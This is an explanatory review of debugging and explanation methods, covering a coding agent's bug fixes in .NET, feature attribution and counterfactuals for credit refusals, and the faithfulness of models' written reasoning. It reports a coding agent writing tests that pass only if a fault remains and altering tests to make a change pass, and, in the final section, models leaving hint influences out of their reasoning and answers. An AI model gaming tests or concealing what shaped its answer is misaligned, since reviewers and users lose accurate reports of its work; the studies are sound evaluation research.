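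*Fix longstanding regex interpreter bug around lazy loops with empty matches*, a later GitHub change, resolved LGL-Ben's report. Its description contains the answer to Toub's question. The engine keeps a stack, a kind of list, of the positions where captured text begins. When a certain kind of loop in the pattern matched nothing, the engine added a placeholder to this stack anyway. If the rest of the pattern then matched without the engine going back to try again, the placeholder stayed on the stack, and the engine treated it as a real position when processing later parts of the pattern.

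| Part of the explanation | Bank balance | .NET regex engine |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering inputs | Accounts with repeated amounts | Patterns that repeat something as few times as possible, where that something can match nothing |
| Location | Line 3 | The instruction that manages these loops |
| Wrong internal state | A deposit missing from the set | A leftover placeholder among the starting positions |
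| Visible symptom | A balance that is too low | Text captured from the wrong place, overflows or hangs |

The change closed five bug reports that users had filed over several years about different symptoms. A check that only kept the engine within bounds would have left the placeholder on the stack, and might have replaced a crash with a wrong match, which users are less likely to notice. The reviewer who approved the change thanked its author for the description and said the fix would have been hard to understand without it.

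*Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (Toub, 2026), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, reviews the agent's work on the main .NET repository. By late March 2026 the agent had proposed 878 changes, including 317 bug fixes. Maintainers accepted 69.4 per cent of the bug fixes they had decided on. Toub found that vague bug reports led to patches that might fix a symptom but miss the root cause.

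Even a clear report did not guarantee a complete repair. A colleague of Toub's reported a bug in .NET's decoder for Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and included an example and a hint about the cause. When the input contained whitespace, the decoder gave a false error that there was too little space for its output. The agent's fix was correct for the reported case and the maintainers accepted it, but the colleague then found variations it did not cover and had to write a second fix. Toub counts the agent's fix as a success, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of whether the agent found all the inputs that trigger a fault.

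Toub also describes asking the agent to make the regex engine reject some odd patterns it had always accepted. The agent made the change cleanly but had to alter existing tests to get them to pass. Toub read those tests, realised that the developers had allowed the patterns deliberately, and closed the request. Tests can also mislead reviewers, because the agent sometimes wrote new ones that would pass only if an existing fault remained.

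### Ranked lists of suspect lines

Before language models, researchers put much of their effort into tools that rank lines of code by how suspicious they are. Tarantula, an early example, compares how often failing and passing tests execute each line. If *f* of the *F* failing tests and *p* of the *P* passing tests execute a line, its score is

(*f*/*F*) / (*f*/*F* + *p*/*P*).

A line that only failing tests execute scores 1, and a line that only passing tests execute scores 0. Any test with at least one deposit executes every line of the `balance` function, so all the lines score 0.5 and the ranking doesn't help locate the fault.

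*Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) recounts how, in 2011, Parnin and Orso gave developers lists from Tarantula to help them debug two programs, each with a single fault. The results led Parnin and Orso to question how useful such lists were. *A Fault Localization and Debugging Support Framework driven by Bug Tracking Data* (2021) notes that these tools assume a developer will recognise a fault when she sees the faulty line by itself, which helps explain the results. Line 3 of `balance` looks harmless to anyone who hasn't thought about two equal deposits. Even a perfect ranking would give the developer only the location, and she would still have to work out the inputs and the internal state.

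Developers rarely adopted these tools. They kept using logs, debuggers and stack traces (lists of the function calls in progress when a program crashed), which at least show some of what the program was doing. A ranked list can still be a reasonable place to start. In one later experiment, most developers consulted the list before inspecting the code and tests.

Surveys show that developers wanted debugging tools to explain faults as well as locate them. In 2016 Kochhar and colleagues surveyed 386 practitioners from more than 30 countries, and over 85 per cent thought it important that a debugging tool give its rationale. *On Usefulness of the Deep-Learning-Based Bug Localization Models to Practitioners* (2019) reports that about 91 per cent expected a tool to place the fault at least among its top five suspects. In 2022 Noller and colleagues found that developers considered an explanation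 of the bug the most helpful addition to an automatically generated patch.

These answers describe what developers thought they would want. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) points out that the makers of several fault-finding tools described them as explainable, but few studies had tried the tools on people.

### What developers do with an agent's explanations

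In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers at Microsoft use a coding agent on 33 open issues in projects they had worked on before. When the agent changed code, the developers inspected the changed lines 67 per cent of the time and its explanation 31 per cent of the time. In a questionnaire afterwards, they ranked detailed explanations of code changes as the least important of the agent's features.

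The earlier surveys concerned a different kind of explanation, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict them. The agent typically summarised its changes, which a developer can see by reading the code, whereas the developers in Noller's study wanted to know what was wrong with the program. Kumar's participants also asked about the existing code more often than about the agent's changes, in 27 per cent of their prompts compared with 11 per cent.

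Several participants also complained that the explanations were too long, and one searched the web for a documentation link without noticing that the agent had already supplied it. Others lost confidence because, when they disagreed, the agent immediately replaced its explanation with one that seemed to contradict it. A developer given contradictory explanations of a fault has to work out which, if either, is correct.

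Participants resolved all 5 bugs that affected only the user interface, where they could check a repair by looking at the screen, but only 5 of the 13 others. Agents have improved greatly since this study in early 2025, so the success rates are out of date. The findings about reading habits may hold for longer, although most participants were new to the agent and all of them worked for one company.

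Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Programming by Chat*, studied a much larger group without observing them directly. They analysed almost 75,000 messages that 899 developers typed to AI assistants in 11,579 sessions between September 2024 and March 2026. Developers reported a failure in 24 per cent of the messages. They usually described a symptom, such as a table that did not update until they refreshed the page, or pasted an error log, leaving the assistant to work out the cause.

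Only 4 per cent of messages asked the assistant to check code or its results. Developers may have done more checking than this suggests, because the messages do not record what they read or tested themselves. Two-thirds of the projects had a single contributor, so professional teams may work differently.

A developer who starts with only a symptom depends on the assistant for the rest of the explanation and has no diagnosis of her own to compare with it. Toub already had a hypothesis about the cause when assigning the agent an intermittent failure in .NET's code for handling JSON, a common data format, and included it in the request. The agent confirmed the hypothesis and wrote a fix, which took about ten minutes to review. By contrast, Toub estimated that colleagues would need five to nine hours to review nine changes started from a phone during a single flight, some of them complicated.

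### When the fault is in a trained model

A trained model has no equivalent of a faulty line of code. The code that trains and runs it may be correct, and the fault may come from the data. In many models, every input passes through the same weights, so a developer cannot narrow the search by checking which parts ran.

Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, ran three surveys on whether explanation methods help developers who build AI into software. In the largest, people with more technical experience wanted fewer explanations of ordinary applications, such as email, than other participants did, but about as many explanations of applications that use AI. The second survey asked 17 students and professionals about the feature attribution methods SHAP and LIME. Participants were evenly split on whether the methods were helpful, and two-thirds did not think the methods would help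 them judge how far to trust a system.

For the third survey, Weber planted faults in data on California house prices. Weber replaced the income figure in a quarter of the records with house values above $200,000 and swapped the labels of two features, longitude and the number of households. Twenty-one participants then used SHAP and LIME to check whether the system worked as intended. Two found one of the faults with SHAP, and one found a fault with LIME. Participants still reported high confidence in the model and felt they understood it.

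Because the labels were swapped, latitude appeared to matter a great deal and longitude very little, which is odd for two coordinates of the same place. Nothing in the scores identified this as a fault, so participants had to spot it themselves, much as developers using Tarantula had to recognise a fault from a line of code. Two-thirds of the participants were students, and more experienced developers might have done better. Weber notes that neither method was designed for debugging.

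A developer who found the income fault would have to restore the records or collect new ones, and then retrain the model. She would also need to know which inputs the fault affects. She can state this exactly for the `balance` function, because only accounts with repeated amounts can go wrong. For the model, she may have to estimate it by comparing predictions with known prices for different kinds of area. Correcting line 3 doesn't change the balances of other accounts, but retraining can change any prediction, so she also has to test the inputs that the model handled well before.

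If a credit model had a fault like this, a lawyer contesting a refusal would need to know how it affected her client. The developer would need to know about every applicant it could affect, including those the lender wrongly accepted. Both need a faithful explanation, but usually only the developer can check it by running the model. The GDPR and Regulation B duties to explain concern the individual decision, so a lender can comply without telling the lawyer who else the fault affected.

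## Scores for input features, and changes that would alter the result

American lenders that use complex models often choose the reasons for a refusal notice by feature attribution. Software scores each of the applicant's features for its share in the result, and the lender lists the features with the highest scores, as Cheon, Friedler and Ustun describe in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024). Developers use the same methods to look for model faults, as Weber's participants did with the house prices. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. Software can produce either kind of explanation by running the model on altered inputs, without anyone having to understand the model's weights.

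### How SHAP and LIME work

SHAP is probably the most popular attribution method. State and colleagues counted 193 million downloads of its Python package by February 2024, compared with 1.5 million for DiCE, one of the counterfactual methods they showed to legal experts.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. It uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among the people who took part. In SHAP, features take the place of people and the model's output takes the place of the proceeds. The score for feature *i* is its Shapley value:

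*φᵢ* = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and an exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have reference values, usually drawn from past applicants. The second bracket is therefore the effect of switching feature *i* from its reference value to the applicant's value after the features in *S* have switched.

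The first bracket is a weight equal to the probability that exactly the features in *S* switch before *i* when the features switch one at a time in a random order. A Shapley value is therefore the average effect of switching a feature, over all possible orders. The values for all the features add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference output.

Calculating exact scores requires the output for every set of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of sets. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) calculated exact scores for a dataset with 7 features, which has 128 sets. For a credit dataset with 20 features, which has more than a million sets, they used a sample of 3,000.

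LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the model near one applicant. It creates many altered versions of her application, runs the model on them and fits a simpler model *g*, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the results. The best *g* is the one that minimises

Σ_z *π*(*z*) [ *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) ]² + *Ω*(*g*)

where *f*(*z*) is the original model's output for an altered version *z*, and *g*(*z*) is the simpler model's output. The weight *π*(*z*) shrinks as *z* becomes less like the real application, and *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. The feature weights in *g* are the scores.

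### Two reasons, either of which is enough

Suppose a lender's model gives 65 points to an applicant with low debt and a long credit history, and the pass mark is 60. High debt, a short credit history, or both together lower the score by 10 points. An applicant with both problems therefore scores 55, and the lender refuses her. With the problem-free applicant as the reference, the Shapley values are −5 points for high debt and −5 points for a short credit history.

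| Order of switching | Effect of high debt | Effect of short history |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first, then history | −10 | 0 |
| History first, then debt | 0 | −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −5 | −5 |

The two scores correctly add up to the 10 points she lost. But if she pays off her debt, expecting to gain 5 points and reach the pass mark, she will still score 55 because her credit history is short, so she has to fix both problems to pass.

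A refusal notice based on these scores would list high debt and short credit history. The lender scored both factors, so the notice would probably satisfy Regulation B. It would still mislead an applicant who assumed that addressing one of the reasons would help. If her credit history were short only because a record was missing, her lawyer might wrongly expect that restoring the record would overturn the refusal.

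A developer might dismiss a real fault. Suppose a programming error drops old accounts and makes this applicant's history look short. The developer corrects the error, reruns the application and sees the same 55 points. She might conclude that the error was harmless, even though it makes the system refuse every applicant with low debt whose old accounts it drops.

The scores also depend on choices that the reader of a notice never sees. If the reference is a group of past applicants split equally among the four combinations of debt and history, the average score is 57.5 and each problem's Shapley value falls to −1.25. LIME gives −5 for each problem if it weights the four combinations equally and has no complexity penalty. If each changed feature cuts a version's weight to a quarter of what it was, LIME gives −2, and the scores approach zero as the weighting concentrates on the closest versions.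 A score near zero correctly indicates that changing one feature does nothing, but it doesn't show that changing both would reverse the decision.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. They look for an altered application *x′* that solves

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ* ( *f*(*x′*) − *y′* )² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

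where *x* is the real application, *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the altered one, and *y′* is the output the applicant wants. The distance *d* measures how much the application has changed. The number *λ* sets how much missing the target matters compared with the size of the change, and in practice the software raises *λ* until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature typically varies, and then adding up the results. Otherwise €1,000 of income would count a thousand times as much as one year in a job.

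In the example, let the target be 65 points and let each cured problem count as a distance of 1.

| Altered application | Model's output | Quantity to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 55 | 100*λ* |
| One problem cured | 55 | 100*λ* + 1 |
| Both problems cured | 65 | 2 |

Fixing only one problem is never the best choice, and fixing both is best once *λ* exceeds 0.02. The explanation would be: "With low debt and a long credit history, you would have scored 65 and we would have approved your application." The Court of Justice suggested this kind of statement for CK, and unlike the two scores of −5, it gives the applicant correct advice. But it does not show how the two problems combine, because it would also be true of a model in which each problem lowered the score by 5 points and the pass mark was 65.

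Most decisions have more than one counterfactual. Cheon and colleagues describe an invented loan applicant with three existing loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her if she had two loans or none, but not if she had one. It would also approve her with a guarantor, however many loans she had. The lender could truthfully tell her either "You would have been approved with two loans" or "You would have been approved with a guarantor." If she responded to the first by paying off two loans instead of one, she would be refused again.

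DiCE deals with this by offering several different counterfactuals. But someone still has to choose what counts as a small change, and readers want different things. A lawyer who suspects discrimination would want to see what happens when only the applicant's sex changes, and a lender has little reason to volunteer that. With LORE, the rule-based method in State and colleagues' study, participants found it unclear what would happen if the customer's circumstances also changed in ways the rule did not mention.

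Some changes are impossible. Applicants can't become younger, and adding a year to their credit history takes a year, so they also get a year older. Cheon and colleagues include such limits as constraints in the search. They also show that there may be no feasible change that would alter the result. In one of their invented datasets, the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings.

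### Delta debugging

Developers have an older technique that resembles the search for a counterfactual. Delta debugging, which Zeller developed in the late 1990s, can take an input that makes a program fail and remove parts of it for as long as the program still fails. Suppose a bank customer has made deposits of 100, 45.67, 20, 45.67, 60, 10, 75 and 30, and the faulty `balance` function returns too little. The search runs as follows:

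1. Try only the first four deposits. The balance is still too low, so discard the other four.
2. Try the first two of these, and then the last two. Both balances are correct, so neither pair is enough to cause the failure.
3. Remove one deposit at a time instead. The balance is still too low without the 100, so discard it.
4. The balance is also too low without the 20, so discard that as well.
5. Removing either of the two remaining deposits makes the balance correct, so stop.

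The developer is left with 45.67 and 45.67, which makes the triggering condition easy to guess. Tarantula's ranking gave no such clue because it scored every line of the function the same.

Delta debugging in this form looks for a small part of the input that preserves the failure, whereas a counterfactual is a small change that removes the unwanted result. The two searches give different answers for the refused applicant. Delta debugging might remove the high debt, find that the model still refuses her, and stop with the short credit history as the only reason. If it removed the short history first, it would stop with the high debt. Either result is a good test case for a developer, because it reproduces the refusal with as little other input as possible, but it would be a poor explanation for the applicant, who would learn about only one of her two problems.

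Both techniques can also produce inputs that make no sense. Cutting pieces out of a file can leave one that the program cannot open, and changing one feature can produce a record of a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. Both kinds of tool therefore need rules about which inputs are acceptable.

### Disagreement between attribution methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which one method counted bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

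The researchers then compared six methods on real data: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, meaning the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. They measured how many of the top features two methods shared, whether those features had the same rank and sign, and how similarly the methods ordered features overall.

| Data | What the researchers compared | Result |
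|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, 7 features | Rankings of all features, for each pair of methods | 10 of the 15 pairs ranked features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants |
| News articles | Share of the top 11 words with the same rank | Below 0.1 for most pairs |
| Photographs divided into large regions | Correlation between LIME's and SHAP's rankings | 0.90 |
| Photographs, pixel by pixel | Correlation between two gradient methods (Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) | 0.001 |

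Disagreement tended to increase with the number of features. It was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression, which is close to a weighted sum of the features.

Two methods can give the same feature different scores and both be correct. Suppose a model adds 2 points to an applicant's score for every €1,000 of income, and one applicant has exactly the average income. The gradient for income is 2, because each extra €1,000 would raise her score by 2 points. With the average as the reference, the SHAP score for income is 0, because her income is the same as the reference. A reader who sees only that one method ranks income first and the other ranks it last cannot tell that both are correct.

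People who use these methods often have no good way to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When one of the explanations came from SHAP, participants chose it 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the least popular method. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about whether the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had seen such disagreements at work, 7 relied on personal rules of thumb, 5 had no way to resolve them and only 2 proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. Even an honest lender's choice of method can therefore determine which reasons an applicant receives.

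*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree about them more often. This could spare developers some confusion, but it weakens Fresz and colleagues' suggestion of using agreement as a warning system, because agreement produced by the training is not independent confirmation.

### Models with the same scores and different behaviour

Compare the lender's model with a second one in which each problem costs 5 points regardless of the other.

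| Applicant's problems | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 65 |
| High debt only | 55 | 60 |
| Short history only | 55 | 60 |
| Both | 55 | 55 |
| Shapley value of each problem | −5 | −5 |

An applicant with both problems gets the same result and the same two scores from either model, so nobody could tell from the scores which model the lender used. Paying off her debt would get her approved under the second model but not under the first.

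Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is very general. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

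Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly raising an applicant's income would raise or lower her output, and has some rule for reading the answer off the income score. Let sensitivity be the probability that the rule correctly answers "lower", and specificity the probability that it correctly answers "raise", each measured on the model where the rule does worst. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

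No rule can do better than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for both. The same limit applies to determining whether a feature affects the output at all near the applicant's value.

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. If the reference is the training data, one past applicant with an income outside that range is enough. The proof also assumes that the lender uses a type of model flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are. The yes-or-no features in the table don't vary continuously, so the proof doesn't cover them, but they present the same difficulty.

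The proof starts with two models, one in which higher income raises the output for inputs close to the applicant's and one in which it lowers the output. Because the scores depend on the reference data, changing how a model behaves on inputs far from hers changes her scores without changing the effect of a small rise in her income. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such changes can produce any score, so they adjust the two models until the scores match.

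This result concerns worst cases, so it does not mean that SHAP misleads most users. Someone who knows more about the model, for instance that it is linear, may avoid the problem. But Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a simple family of curves with one feature, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, and found that under certain conditions the sign of the score gave the wrong direction for 25 to 50 per cent of them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the two-reasons example, one score of −10 for debt and history together would be much less likely to mislead than two scores of −5.

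To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of ordinary records and three of images. They took 20 examples from each dataset, changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the response about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better for some of the ordinary records, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

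The experiment on direction is less damaging to SHAP than it looks. The researchers treated a higher score as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This reading fails even for a linear model. If higher income raises the output, an applicant who earns less than average has a negative SHAP score for income, although raising her income would still raise the output. A careful user would take her income into account when reading the score. This objection does not apply to the theorem, which covers every rule for reading the scores, including rules that use the applicant's own values.

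Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that testers decide exactly what they want to know, then run the model enough times to find out. In one of their examples, a tester wants to know whether a 5 per cent change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would find more than 90 per cent of such cases without any false alarms. A lender can easily do that many runs, but a lawyer without access to the model cannot do any. The number of runs needed also grows exponentially with the number of features the tester varies together.

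### Whether the listed reasons could change the decision

Cheon and colleagues put this advice into practice for refusal notices. They define a feature's responsiveness score as the proportion of feasible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval:

*μⱼ*(*x*) = Pr( *f*(*x* + *a*) = approval | *a* ∈ *Aⱼ*(*x*) )

Here *x* is the application and *Aⱼ*(*x*) is the set of possible changes to feature *j*, along with any effects they have on other features. The 24-year-old with three loans could have two, one or none, and the model would approve her in two of these three cases, so her number of loans scores 2/3. Having a guarantor scores 1, and her age, which she cannot change, scores 0.

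The researchers trained models on three public lending datasets and produced notices listing up to four features for every refused applicant. They then checked whether changing any listed feature by itself could have led to approval. These are the results for logistic regression:

| Dataset | Refused applicants whom one change could help | SHAP notices listing such a change | LIME notices listing such a change |
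|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

In the home equity data, 77.3 per cent of SHAP notices listed no feature that could reverse the decision by itself. Much of this was unavoidable, because no single change would have helped 59 per cent of the refused applicants: 36.8 per cent needed to change at least two features and 22.2 per cent could not get approval at all. Where one change could have helped, SHAP notices listed a useful feature for slightly more than half of the applicants. The omissions were mostly avoidable in the German credit data, where one change could have helped about three-quarters of the refused applicants but none of their SHAP notices listed the feature to change.

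Leaving out features that nobody can change raised the share of German credit notices with a useful feature from zero to 34.9 per cent, still less than half of what was possible. Cheon and colleagues' own notices always listed useful features, but this was guaranteed because their method selects features by whether they are useful.

Both problems in the two-reasons example have a responsiveness score of 0. Cheon and colleagues prove that when every feature scores 0, either the applicant cannot win approval or she has to change several features together. If she has to change several together, they suggest warning her that the listed features do not work independently. If she cannot win approval, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying developers or regulators.

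Responsiveness scores are more useful alongside the principal reasons for a refusal than in place of them. American lenders could not lawfully make the replacement, because Regulation B entitles a refused applicant to the principal reasons whether or not she can do anything about them. The replacement could also hide discrimination. If a model refused everyone over 60, the notice would omit age because applicants cannot change it, and an applicant's lawyer would not learn from it why she was refused.

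Even when an explanation identifies a useful feature, an applicant may not know what to do. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with exact amounts, one applicant was using 99 per cent of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66 per cent, rejected her at 55 per cent, and approved her again at 50 per cent or less. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, changing income alone would have led to approval only if it fell by at least 581. Applicants can do little with this information, but it is valuable to a developer because it shows that the lending model can favour a lower income. A SHAP score for income would not have revealed this fault.

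### Attribution tested on faulty models

Developers mostly want to know whether attribution helps them find faults they don't already know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested this by building faults into image classifiers. In one experiment they put every bird in the training data in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model could then sort pictures of empty skies and forests with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

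The attribution methods highlighted the background. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted areas were to a map that put all the weight on the background. Identical images score 1 on this measure, and random noise scored almost 0. LIME scored 0.59 and SHAP 0.58. They scored 0.88 and 0.78 against a looser map, which was based on how each method scored the background without an animal.

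Wrong labels were much harder to detect. The researchers swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images. They then compared each method's output for a mislabelled image with its output from a model that had learned the correct label. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a developer looking at the highlighted areas would probably not notice anything wrong. When the researchers replaced some of a model's weights with random numbers, several methods that modify the gradient calculation produced almost the same picture as before.

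In a separate experiment, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. They saw the model's predictions and attribution maps from one of three gradient methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the method, and 2 or 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds, which some participants still recommended. Participants firmly rejected the models with wrong labels or random weights, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. The maps might matter more in a task where testers cannot recognise a wrong answer themselves.

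In the background experiment, the researchers knew which irrelevant signal the model might rely on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, assumed that the user does not know this signal. Under this assumption, the methods they tested were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a sound model relied on an irrelevant signal. This matches the results of Weber's experiment with house prices.

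*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals, and proposes comparing explanations from models that rely on an irrelevant signal with those from models that do not. This is a reasonable way to evaluate an explanation method in the laboratory. It is harder to use on a real model, because a developer checking for an unknown fault seldom has a version of the model known to be free of it.

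### Questions that attribution answers correctly

Defenders of attribution can fairly reply that these tests often require properties that the scores' definitions don't guarantee. A SHAP score measures how much a feature contributed to the difference between an applicant and the reference group. Regulation B's commentary lets lenders use nearly the same measure, ranking factors by how far the applicant's points fall below the average for all applicants. If each factor contributes a fixed number of points and the reference group is all applicants, the SHAP score equals this shortfall with the sign reversed.

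SHAP also identifies both problems in the two-reasons example. A but-for test that changes one feature at a time would find neither, and delta debugging would find only one. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly predict the effect of a sufficiently small change. The background experiment suggests that attribution can confirm a specific suspicion when a tester knows which part of the input to check. However, one of State and colleagues' experts was rightly wary of reading a SHAP chart as advice. The expert suspected that the chart was misleading because it seemed to imply that moving money from savings to a current account would improve a customer's chances.

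A simple model removes much of the difficulty. In a scorecard that adds up separate points for each factor, fixing a problem that takes off 5 points always raises the score by 5. The applicant's lawyer can do the sum on paper if she has the points table, which is largely what the expert in CK's case wanted the agency to disclose.

A simple model need not be much less accurate than a complex one. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, logistic regression and a neural network were both 84 per cent accurate on the data about defendants, and logistic regression was more accurate on the German credit data, at 74 per cent against 70. These datasets are small, and a large lender might gain more from a complex model, but it should have to demonstrate the gain before giving up a model that people can read.

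However, the reasons on a notice may not be useful even when the model is simple. The SHAP and LIME results in the table of lending data all come from logistic regression, which is a simple model. A feature can count heavily against an applicant even though the applicant cannot change it, or changing it would not raise the score to the pass mark. The lender has to check this separately, which is easy with a scorecard.

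### Checking text about the scores

Most applicants would rather read a sentence than a chart. A language model can turn scores into sentences, but this introduces new errors. Pratama and Tseng's 2026 audit of credit-scoring explanations found that language models sometimes reversed the sign of a score, even with careful instructions, so an applicant could read that her high debt had helped her application.

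*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes an automatic check for such errors. Pan, Meng and Suk trained a small language model to estimate how much an advanced mathematics course would raise a student's chance of going to a four-year college, and explain each estimate in words. The check tests whether the stated contributions add up to the estimate, whether the text gives each cited factor with its actual value and sign, and whether every number in the text comes from the underlying calculation. The check passed 98.8 per cent of 1,834 explanations.

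They chose not to rely mainly on SHAP, partly because it divides the joint effect of two features between them and never leaves any of the estimate unexplained. They instead list the most important joint effect separately and report how much of the estimate remains unexplained. The same approach would make the two-reasons example much clearer. Starting from 65 points, the explanation would subtract 10 for high debt and 10 for short history, then add back 10 because the two overlap. A reader could see that fixing only one problem would also remove the overlap, leaving the score at 55. Two scores of −5 also bring the total to 55, so both explanations would pass an arithmetic check.

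The check compares the text with the calculation, so it cannot detect a mistake in the calculation. Pan and colleagues measured this in a simulation where they knew the true effect for every person. When the language model learned from realistic estimates rather than the true effects, about 26 per cent of the factors it cited had no influence on how much a person would benefit. In one version, only about 3 per cent of people would not benefit from the treatment. The language model recommended the treatment to everyone it would harm, and 99.8 per cent of all its explanations in that version passed the check on their figures.

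## Reasoning that a model writes out

A language model can explain its own answer by writing out steps or reasons. Researchers call this text chain of thought when it comes before the answer. It is easy to produce, reads like a colleague's argument, and can mention things that feature scores usually don't cover, such as a precedent or the purpose of a function. But the model generates the explanation in the same way as it generates the answer, so a fluent explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer.

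### How the text relates to the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It runs all the text so far through its layers, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes an answer with reasoning as two steps:

*c* ~ *M*( · | *x*), then *ŷ* ~ *M*( · | *x*, *c*)

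Here *M* is the model, *x* the question, *c* the reasoning and *ŷ* the answer, and ~ means the model draws the text from its probabilities. The answer depends on both the question and the reasoning. If the model can get the answer from the question alone, the reasoning may not affect the answer, even if it looks relevant.

For a long calculation this is much less likely. The model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and writing down an intermediate result lets it use that result later, so part of the calculation has to happen in the text. However, models need written reasoning for fewer tasks than they used to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's leading models, reports that when testers prevented the model from reasoning in writing, it could still do far more than its predecessors, including tasks that required it to give a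 number immediately. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can manage without written reasoning may be about ten times as long as before.

Readers often see only a summary of a model's reasoning, or only the reasons given in its final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that models often acknowledged an influence in their reasoning but left it out of the answer shown to users. A lawyer who reads only the final memorandum could therefore miss a warning in the model's reasoning.

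### Changing the reasoning and planting hints

Testers can check written reasoning by cutting it off partway through and making the model answer immediately. If the answer after the first sentence matches the answer after the full reasoning, the rest probably contributed little. Testers can also alter a step and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Somov and colleagues did this with twelve models in 2026, and predictions often did not change, as Sadhu and colleagues report in their review of earlier work. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the altered step. *RFEval* therefore also accepts a change in the later reasoning as a response to the alteration.

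A model's explanation sometimes leaves out reasoning that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted thoughts into the text where a model reasons. The models' answers changed, but their explanations rarely mentioned the inserted thoughts. When an inserted thought was extreme and had obviously caused the change, even the large model Qwen3-235B disclosed it only 17.9 per cent of the time.

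In the most common test, researchers put a hint in the question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Suppose a firm asks a model whether a clause is enforceable, and the model answers no. The firm asks again, adding that a senior partner thinks the clause is enforceable, and the model now answers yes. If its reasoning discusses only contract law, the reader cannot know that the partner's opinion changed the answer.

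Researchers count only the questions on which the hint changed the answer, and measure how often the reasoning mentions the hint. If 40 out of 100 answers switch to the hinted one and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 25 per cent. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found rates as low as 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on some types of hint.

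Both models are now old, and the rates also depend on how the outputs are classified. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods to classify the same kind of outputs. A language model acting as judge put overall faithfulness at 69.7 per cent, while a combination of keyword rules and a different model put it at 82.6 per cent. For hints that invited the model to agree with the user, the two methods' results differed by 43 percentage points. A vendor that quotes a single faithfulness rate should therefore also have to say how it decided what counted as a disclosure.

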